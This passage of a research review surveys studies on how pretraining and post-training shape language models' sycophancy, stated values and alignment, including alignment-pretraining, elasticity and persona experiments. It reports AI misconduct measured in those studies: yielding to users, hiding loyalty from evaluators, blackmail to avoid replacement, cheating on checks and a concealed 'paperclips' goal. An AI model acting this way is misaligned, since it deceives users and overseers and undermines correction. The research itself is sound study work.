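| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
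| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increases came earlier. On ELEPHANT, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of SFT. On opinions they rose by 8 to 20 points, although most of SmolLM3's increase happened in mid-training.

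Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "largely established during pretraining and SFT". That is good evidence against blaming preference training, but SFT is itself part of post-training, so someone who believes that motivation comes from post-training could accept the ELEPHANT results fairly easily. The base models' scores of about 72% on opinions are harder to reconcile with that belief.

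The study also reports that models' sycophancy scores after SFT were at least 92% of their scores after preference training. This figure overstates the role of SFT on the opinion test, because a model with no leaning scores 50%. Measured from 50%, Olmo 3 had 68% of its final leaning after SFT, and Tülu 3 had 80%. Olmo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks.

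To find which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each network's activity that separates agreeing with the user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. This is fairly weak evidence that the SFT data is responsible. The high-scoring text was full of named people and words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a friendly or personal style. The number of examples is also a poor guide to the effect of preference training, because that training learns from the difference between two responses.

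Another problem is that much of the SFT data came from other AI models that had already gone through preference training. If those models learned from raters to flatter, and a new model learned it from their answers, a checkpoint study would record the change under SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

### Yielding to the user, or just changing answers

Base models need special prompts before they will answer at all. Yang and colleagues used a plain question-and-answer format for ELEPHANT and excluded the base models' incoherent responses from the scores. In the opinion test, they also excluded responses that took no clear side. The remaining responses are probably the most like an assistant's, so they may not represent how the base models usually behave.

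A base model may also change its answer for no particular reason. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, checked for this by having the user make a neutral remark instead of disagreeing: "I have been looking at this particular question again this evening." At the end of Olmo 3's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned its earlier verdict 46% of the time after this remark. Yang and colleagues ran SycEval without a neutral remark, so its high scores for base models probably include a lot of this wavering. The scores may also have fallen after SFT because SFT made the models steadier. Wavering can't explain the opinion scores, because a model that answered at random would score 50%.

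On another test, the base models hardly seem sycophantic. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five base models and their post-trained versions the same multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user suggesting the wrong letter. They counted the questions for which a model gave the right answer without the cue and the suggested wrong answer with it. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 11 questions as a base model and on about 5,950 after post-training. In three of the other families, the base model's count was also below 4% of the post-trained model's.

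The same Llama base model, tested as the starting point for Tülu 3, scored 72% on opinion questions, but the two tests differ. Gupta and colleagues asked for a single letter on questions that mostly have a correct answer, and counted a change only if the letter suggested by the cue became the model's top choice. A base model that kept picking the same letter in an unfamiliar format would appear very resistant to the cue. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so a slight leaning toward the user's view can determine the model's answer.

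The exception in Gupta and colleagues' study was Qwen2.5, whose base model followed the cues more often than its post-trained version. Alibaba had used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, though their comparison can't test it. If they are right, a base model can pick up an assistant's habits from its pretraining data.

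### How much a model yields, and where

Huang and Cai made the most detailed study, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is one model's path from pretraining to release. They used 240 short moral stories. In one, the narrator puts peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend who is "deathly allergic to nuts". The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then gave the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They ran each story twice, once with "wrong" as the first verdict and once with "acceptable".

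The amount of yielding is the average, over all the stories and both starting verdicts, of

P(model drops its verdict after an opposing opinion) − P(model drops it after a neutral remark).

If a model drops its verdict 60% of the time when the user disagrees and 20% of the time after a neutral remark, the amount is the difference, 0.40.

For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the amount was 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage. It rose to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. It was 0.54 in the finished base model, so a study that started from that model would have attributed the disposition to pretraining in general. The rise is hard to assign to either side of a two-stage division because it happened in mid-training.

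Other things changed along with the data, and Huang and Cai say they can locate such changes "without isolating a causal ingredient". Perhaps the model mainly learned how conversations work. Its tendency to follow the user's opinion hardly changed over the same steps when that opinion was part of the opening question and the model had no earlier verdict to abandon. This suggests the jump had more to do with backing down in a conversation than with following opinions in general.

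The timing differed in other lineages. K2-Horizon yielded from its first public checkpoint. Apertus, a model from a Swiss public project, showed little yielding until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. In most lineages, the behaviour was present before post-training, which then increased or decreased it. The median absolute change from base model to release was 0.11.

An average doesn't show which stories make a model yield. Two models could each yield on half the stories with no story in common. Huang and Cai therefore made an item map for each checkpoint, which records how strongly the user's disagreement affects the model on each story. Hermes-3 and Meta's Instruct model share the Llama 3.1 8B base, but disagreement affects them very differently on the peanut story. An opposing opinion raises Hermes-3's chance of dropping its verdict from 12% to 94%, but raises the chance for Meta's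 model only from 49% to 60%.

To find out when the final map forms, they tried to predict a released model's map from earlier checkpoints. They began with a prediction based only on how the earlier checkpoint behaved without pressure, then added its item map and calculated

share of error removed = 1 − (error with the item map) / (error without it),

using squared errors on stories they had held out. For Tülu 3 8B, the map from its own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error. The map of a sibling, a model with the same base but different post-training, removed 19%. In the six models they compared in this way, the base model's map removed at most 15%.

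The preference-training checkpoint should predict well, because little training separates it from the released model. The low figures for base models and siblings are more informative, because they show that models with the same pretraining can end up yielding in different places. SFT usually determines part of the map, and preference training most of the rest. Several Olmo 3 models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on tasks, and their base model predicted much more of their maps, between 33% and 94%.

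A model's overall tendency to yield is therefore usually visible before post-training, but the particular cases in which it yields mostly take shape during post-training. Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict which fifth of the stories would make the released 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 yield most. The predictions were 90% correct with the model's own preference-training checkpoint but only 50% correct with a sibling, compared with 20% for picking stories at random.

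### Swapping the chosen and rejected responses

Knowing when a behaviour appears doesn't establish what caused it. To test a cause, Blank, Ying and colleagues changed the preference data and retrained the models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and measured how often each model switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues had found an increase of only 3.3 points for the same model at the same stage, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

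In almost half of Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model is better, but it also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on the pairs from these two models produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, even though only 11 of the dataset's 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and the assistant doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of them. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

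The mathematics of DPO suggests why. If model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the choices is log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)], where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models write response y. Putting this into the formula for the best new model gives

new probability ∝ starting probability × [p_C(y)/p_R(y)]^(1/β).

Training therefore favours anything that C does more often than R, whether or not the developers wanted to teach it. The formula can't explain how the effect spreads from ordinary prompts to arguments over facts. But the prediction held up well across 15 further pairs of models, where the log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

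DPO slightly lowered sycophancy in the official version of Tülu 3, whose preference data used responses from a varied pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the same two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the sycophancy rate measured after SFT. So preference training can cause sycophancy, as people had long suspected, even when no human rater rewards flattery. Its effect depends on the data, and averaging across models can make the stage look unimportant if some models' scores rose and others' fell.

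### When models acquire stated values

Researchers have also traced the positions models take on political and moral questions. These positions are only stated values, and a model that gives a generous answer about immigration might still treat an immigrant unfairly in a task.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on two common datasets and repeatedly asked them questions during training, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The WildChat dataset contains people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. Training on WildChat made the smaller Llama 38 points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration, and nearly all of this change happened in the first 9% of the run. Training on Alpaca barely changed its neutrality but made it 15 points more likely to support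 immigration. Each dataset leans the same way as the models trained on it, although people use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them, because the chosen and rejected responses in standard datasets usually take the same position. But SimPO, a preference method, raised support on climate questions by 27 points with a standard dataset, more than training on Alpaca had moved the smaller Llama on immigration. When they built pairs whose responses took opposite positions, DPO changed the model's stance considerably. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, changed the model's support for immigration by at most 2 points.

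SFT also seems to matter a great deal in at least one family of frontier models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely resembled the released ones in their responses to ethical dilemmas and harmful requests, and in cheating on a programming task. The researchers were surprised, and warn that the finding may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

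How firmly such values persist depends on the method of later training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on answers to survey questions on which majorities of Democrats and Republicans disagreed, varying the share of answers from each party. On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The paper then tested two ways of removing these preferences. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle, however partisan it had been, while DPO on balanced data left the preferences nearly unchanged. Whether a preference appeared superficial or deeply held would therefore depend on which method was used to test it.

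A model's history can matter even when it doesn't show in the model's current answers. Liu and colleagues compared models that had leaned Republican since their first stage with models that started neutral and came to lean Republican later. One test, which tried to override the preference without retraining, flipped 2% of answers in the models that had always leaned Republican and 10% in those that had started neutral.

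Bhatia and colleagues left pretraining out of their study, so their finding that SFT matters more than preference training does not show that SFT matters more than pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the reward model's judgements reflect the values of that base model to a significant degree. More preference data narrowed the differences between reward models with different bases. Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant's values both through the assistant's own base model and through the base of the reward model that scores its answers.

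## Changing the pretraining text and measuring conduct after post-training

Checkpoint studies can show when a disposition appears, but rarely what caused it. A stronger design compares two models with the same size, training procedure and post-training that differ only in some of the text used before post-training. Any difference in their later conduct is then due to that text or to random variation between runs.

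Experiments that change the pretraining text and then measure conduct after post-training test the independence claim, which holds that pretraining does not determine motivation. If the claim is true, identical post-training should produce much the same conduct whatever the model was pretrained on. A full test needs a new pretraining run for every comparison, which is expensive, so researchers use fairly small models or train an existing base model on the new text just before post-training.

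### Marking good and bad text during pretraining

Developers usually pretrain on everything and correct the model afterwards. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison between this approach and building the correction into pretraining. The researchers wanted models to avoid offensive language, keep personal details such as email addresses private, and follow Python's standard style guide. In their best method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and a marker for "good" or "bad" went in front of it. The model still learned to predict the bad sentences, but it learned that they come after the bad marker. To get good text, the researchers gave the model the good marker to continue from.

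The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training gave 0.0011. Deleting the bad documents also worked fairly well, but it reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way and switched to conditional training for only the last half or the last tenth of the data. The score for personal details was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers in the last half and 0.0023 with markers in the last tenth. The models with markers throughout also resisted prompts designed to draw out personal details for much longer.

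This was an argument for starting early, but the models that started late also had fewer marked sentences to learn from, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. It also provides little evidence about motivation, because a model can avoid printing an email address without caring about anyone's privacy, and Korbak and colleagues didn't turn these models into assistants that face choices.

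### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

The web contains a lot of text about AI, from discussions of HAL 9000 to technical papers on deceptive systems. If a model learns from this text what an AI assistant is like, it may behave that way when a prompt casts it as one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

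They measured conduct with 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the current model's values while hiding this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook.

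For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents, such as news stories, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar situation. They generated none for the textbook questions. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. Each model received one set or neither. When a set was included, it made up about 1% of the training text. Other versions received the documents only in mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens afterwards, half of which came from the documents. For one further model, they added no documents and used a blocklist to remove most text about AI from its data.

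All the models then had the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by DPO. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The prompts told the base models that they were an AI and the post-trained models that they were an AI assistant:

| Documents added | Article questions, base | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, base | Textbook questions, post-trained |
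|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| None, and most AI text removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Good AIs, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| Good AIs, mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% | 19.9% |
| Good AIs, extra tokens at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 0.6% | 13.5% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 40.1% | 19.1% |
| Bad AIs, mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 41.3% |
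| Bad AIs, extra tokens at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 67.9% | 42.6% |

After identical post-training, the model with good documents throughout chose the misaligned action 12% of the time on the article questions, compared with 41% for the model with no added documents. This is clear evidence against the independence claim, at least for choices made in answers to written questions.

The bad documents left the post-trained model somewhat worse than the model without documents when they came late, but better, at 27%, when they ran all through pretraining. So models don't simply come to behave like the AIs in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest the reason may be that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it.

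The good documents had little effect on general ability. The average score on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the good documents were included throughout, and to 47% when they came late. The largest drops, of 11 points each, were on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues could do only one run of each kind, so some of these drops may be due to chance.

There is reason to be careful with the main result, because the documents seem to have taught something fairly specific about what an AI does in a high-stakes dilemma. The textbook questions had no matching documents, but they pose the same kind of dilemma, in the same two-option format, as the questions that did. When Tice and colleagues instead trained models on fiction with a kindly AI added, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, the models improved far less. On personality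 tests, post-training removed most of the differences between models.

The post-training also had little effect in the relevant area. It lowered the score of the model without documents only from 45% to 41%, probably because its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking. The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored 13.6% on the article questions with the same prompt, about as well as the model with good documents throughout. Early text may matter less when later training covers the same choices.

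Good documents also gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied a related question with artificial data and a fully controlled pretraining mixture. It reports that the share of misaligned data in pretraining had little effect on how far later misalignment spread from easy tasks, but more effect on how far it spread from hard ones.

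### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that the company released in 2025. The researchers took three copies of a base model that had finished standard pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), trained another on the same number about bad AIs, and left the third unchanged. All three copies then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it could not mask or amplify the effect of the documents. The three models ended up about equally capable.

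On Tice's questions, the model trained on good documents did best, the untouched copy came second, and the model trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than Tice's, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice's models had.

The order did not hold on conversations. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether the models followed the company's rules of conduct, deceived users in situations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, or would blackmail someone to avoid replacement. The model trained on good documents and the model trained on bad ones scored about the same on all but two of these tests. The exceptions were blackmail, where the model trained on good documents did better, and a benchmark of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law, where the model trained on bad documents did better. That benchmark graded answers for things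 like concern for long-term outcomes and respect for human agency.

Models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the untouched copy on every chat test, which suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than how the AIs in them behaved. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on either set made AI misconduct more salient to the model, which might help it learn good conduct later. That would also fit Tice's odd result with bad documents throughout pretraining. The researchers also raise the less comforting possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising a test.

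In the agentic tests, models had chances to break rules secretly while doing a task, or faced programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The model with good documents did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three averages did not differ significantly.

### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
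|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained for the study | Similar to o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens, late |
| Other text alongside | Yes | No |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO, with some safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning, no safety examples |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality tests | The same two-option questions, chat and agentic tests |

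Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the tests. Where both studies used the same questions, both found that good documents helped and that bad documents added late did harm. The effect disappeared in settings that Tice and colleagues never tried, because their models were too weak for long tasks with tools. Their models might have shown no effect there either, and the failure of the *Huckleberry Finn* stories is some evidence of this.

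Reinforcement learning may explain part of the rest. In OpenAI's study, scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, which would tend to close any gap the documents had opened. But it can't have erased all of the documents' effect, because the gap on the two-option questions remained at the end.

The timing and number of the documents are weaker explanations, because Tice and colleagues also got a large effect from 500 million tokens at the end of training, not much more than OpenAI's 340 million. But a larger model might need more documents, and OpenAI's researchers say they may not have used enough. Model size could also matter because OpenAI's models chose well on most of the questions whichever documents they were trained on, which left little room for improvement. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time with the same documents.

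### A motive that 164 examples can reverse

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied several such factors in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world. Their models worked as dispatchers who assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow the Charter, a set of rules that shares work out fairly among qualified crews and never mentions price. Another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. The models were mid-trained on one set or the other, then given ordinary instruction training, and then trained on 8,192 examples of the task. In every example, the fairest choice of crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted both motives equally well.

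The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflict. The largest model had 110 billion parameters and trained on 190 million tokens of documents. It followed the Charter 90% of the time when trained on Charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when trained on profit documents. This fits the reward formula, with the documents setting the odds between the two motives and the examples that suited both leaving those odds unchanged.

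Baines and colleagues next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that went against the documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. The model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

The conflicting 2% of examples could have a large effect even against 190 million tokens, because the other 98% carried no information about which motive was right. If each conflicting example doubled the odds in favour of profit, 164 of them would multiply the odds by 2^164, a number with 50 digits. Real networks don't update so neatly, or the Charter's influence would have vanished altogether. Still, a small share of examples can easily determine which motive a model learns when all the others fit either one. Commercial post-training probably includes such examples, since models sometimes earn rewards by fooling the checker.

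In conversation, the model that had switched to pursuing profit could still describe the Charter's rules, and it endorsed them about as often as the model that obeyed them. Only asking the two models about their values would have revealed almost no difference between them.

The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller model, mid-training on the Charter raised Charter-following by 34 points over a control when the model learned the task from supervised examples, compared with 8 points when it learned the task through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. These results support the suspicion that reinforcement learning contributed to OpenAI's result.

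Mid-training also compensated poorly for gaps in the task examples. When the examples showed only five of the Charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without Charter documents. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing an AI applying them.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they expect that the leading companies have better methods. They also cite more favourable results from Anthropic, in which the effects of training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

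Early documents can also affect motivation indirectly, by changing what a model learns from later training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in a "quarantine" context, marked by an invented word, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the marker and tested it without the marker. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no documents. The rates for other kinds of misconduct were 17% and 41%, respectively. However, the method didn't work reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion parameters, and plainly instructing the model during fine-tuning to give harmful advice was better at preventing risky advice later.

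### Elasticity

If pretraining text has lasting effects, a fine-tuned model might also tend to revert to behaviour it learned from that text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They divide it into resistance, where a pretrained model is hard to move from its original behaviour, and rebound, where a model that has moved further from that behaviour returns to it faster.

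Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits, and a model of limited size has to share its capacity among datasets. Write |D| for the size of a dataset D, and Δ for how much further a small amount of new training pushes the model from that dataset's distribution, measured by KL. Ji and colleagues derive that

|D| × Δ is about the same for every dataset,

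so that Δ(post-training) / Δ(pretraining) ≈ |D(pretraining)| / |D(post-training)|.

The paper compares this to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. The same force stretches every spring, and the stiffer ones stretch less. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 10 billion of post-training data, a disturbance would push the model a thousand times further from the post-training data than from the pretraining data.

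To test resistance, they saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

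To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended up lower. If the unsafe answers had only weakened the effect of the safe training, the models with the most safe training should have stayed safer. Fine-tuning on positive and negative film reviews gave the same pattern. The rebound was larger in bigger models and in models with more pretraining.

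The theory is less certain than these observations. It assumes the model trains on all the datasets together, so it leaves out their order. Order matters, since Tice's documents moved the base model more when 500 million tokens of them came at the end than when 5.5 billion were spread throughout. Baines's results are also hard to reconcile with a law based on data volume, because changing a few hundred task examples had more effect than large changes in the number of documents.

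*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts the elasticity account and extends it to individual examples, arguing that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions do most to trigger its return to pretrained behaviour. Tice and colleagues found no elasticity when they trained their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Misalignment rates stayed near their post-training levels instead of returning to those of the base models. However, this additional training was harmless, whereas Ji's pushed models directly towards unsafe answers.

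Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced rebound but explain it without any special pull towards pretraining. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the tokens in its examples and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently predicts instead. Let a be the chance that the model's answer is aligned. Let N₁ measure how narrow its aligned answers are, and N₂ how narrow its misaligned ones are. (N is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it is 1 if there is only one option and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely ones.) In the simplest version of their formula,

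rebound = −a × N₁ + (1 − a) × N₂.

Suppose both N₁ and N₂ are 0.5. A model that is aligned 90% of the time has a rebound of −0.4, which pushes it towards misconduct. A model that is aligned 10% of the time has a rebound of +0.4, towards good conduct. A model that is aligned 50% of the time has no rebound. Rebound therefore works in both directions, and in the experiments misaligned models reversed too. It is stronger after training on narrow data, which makes a model's answers more alike.

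Elasticity supports part of the depth claim, because it shows that a little further training can undo post-training and that more training of the same narrow kind may not help. It doesn't show that values are shallower than skills, because neither Ji's formula nor Huang's contains anything specific to values. Both would apply equally to a small dataset of chemistry problems. In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language in which every line ends with a double semicolon. The language's eight unusual rules have no moral content, yet fine-tuning on programs that used only four of them made the models less likely to follow the other four.

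Trained conduct can also leave traces in a model after it disappears from the model's answers. Huang and colleagues trained models to behave well, undid this with further training, and then repeated the original training. The models relearned the good behavior much faster than they had learned it the first time.

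## Human-like traits in released assistants and in their internal representations

Training on Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs improved a model's choices, even after identical post-training. Perhaps the documents changed the model's picture of what kind of character an AI assistant is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a general account of why assistants behave as they do.

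The account starts with text prediction. In a story that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. To continue such a story, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots from films. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to refine the model's picture of that character's tastes, beliefs and aims. On this view, just as a theatregoer follows Hamlet's plans rather than Shakespeare's, someone who talks to Claude is mostly dealing with the Assistant character rather than the model that simulates it.

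Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, don't claim this idea is original. Andreas argued in 2022 that language models learn to model the people who wrote their training text, and that a prompt selects one of them. Janus described base models as simulators the same year. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues treated a chatbot's conversation as role play and attributed much of its apparent pursuit of goals to the role, according to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026). Marks and colleagues also credit Byrnes and a 2025 essay by nostalgebraist, the blogger who tested OpenAI's base models for sycophancy.

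### Training examples as evidence about a character

For any training example, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning updates probabilities in the light of evidence:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the training answers.

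Suppose a base model assigns equal probability to a frank assistant, who corrects a user's mistake 90% of the time, and a flatterer, who does so 20% of the time. Each example of a correction multiplies the odds in favour of the frank assistant by 4.5, so after five examples they are about 1,845 to 1. The same examples don't change the odds between the frank assistant and a schemer who corrects mistakes just as often in order to seem trustworthy.

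The formula also explains why training on the same answer can have different effects depending on the context. A programmer who writes insecure code because a teacher asked for a classroom example is being helpful, while one who slips it into a customer's website is careless or malicious. Training on the second kind of example should therefore change the Assistant's character in a way that training on the first does not.

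Marks and colleagues think the strict form goes somewhat too far, because post-trained models do some things that a pure text predictor would not.

### Blazers, ancestors and paperclips

When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did.

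Nobody appears to have rewarded these behaviors, so Marks and colleagues trace them to the human characters in the pretraining text. Some of the examples are stronger evidence than others. Almost everyone who writes about evolution says "our ancestors", so a model could repeat the phrase without simulating anybody. The blazer is better evidence because it fits a particular person making a delivery. The panic may be better still, since training for good results should have discouraged it.

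Anthropic's short summary *The persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". But Anthropic also trains Claude to be warm and conversational, so some of the resemblance is deliberate. More recent pretraining data also contain plenty of text by and about earlier chatbots, and a new model may pick up human mannerisms from that text.

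In another example, which concerns motives directly, researchers wrote the first sentence of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which was about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", planned to keep this hidden, and then gave the user an ordinary helpful answer. An AI that takes over the world to make paperclips is a common character in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to imagine any part of Claude's post-training that would reward an interest in paperclips.

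The researchers' opening words had already told the model that there was a secret goal, so its answer isn't evidence that Claude wanted paperclips. But the model still had to name some goal, and it named paperclips because pretraining had made that motive much more likely than others, at least for an AI with something to hide.

Assistants also make mistakes that few people would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the limits of the underlying model, just as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will give a character the same false belief. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour, because human-like behaviour supports it and other behaviour can be explained as the model playing the character badly. Evidence from inside the network is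 harder to dismiss.

### Features that respond to villains

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called its activity. Many concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns of increase and decrease across those numbers. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds, like those in Du and colleagues' study, are such directions.

An autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the post-trained version too, which suggests that post-training preserves most of the model's concepts. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Those features often concerned refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions.

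In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this method to find out why training a model on bad advice in a narrow area makes it misbehave broadly. They trained an autoencoder on GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity while it wrote.

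The most powerful feature was one that Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic-book villain, and when they turned it down in the fine-tuned models, the misconduct declined. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the reasoning of some reasoning models that were rewarded for bad answers.

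These results are evidence of causation, not just correlation, because changing the feature changed the model's behavior. They also make it likely that fine-tuning drew on a kind of character the model had already learned from its pretraining data.

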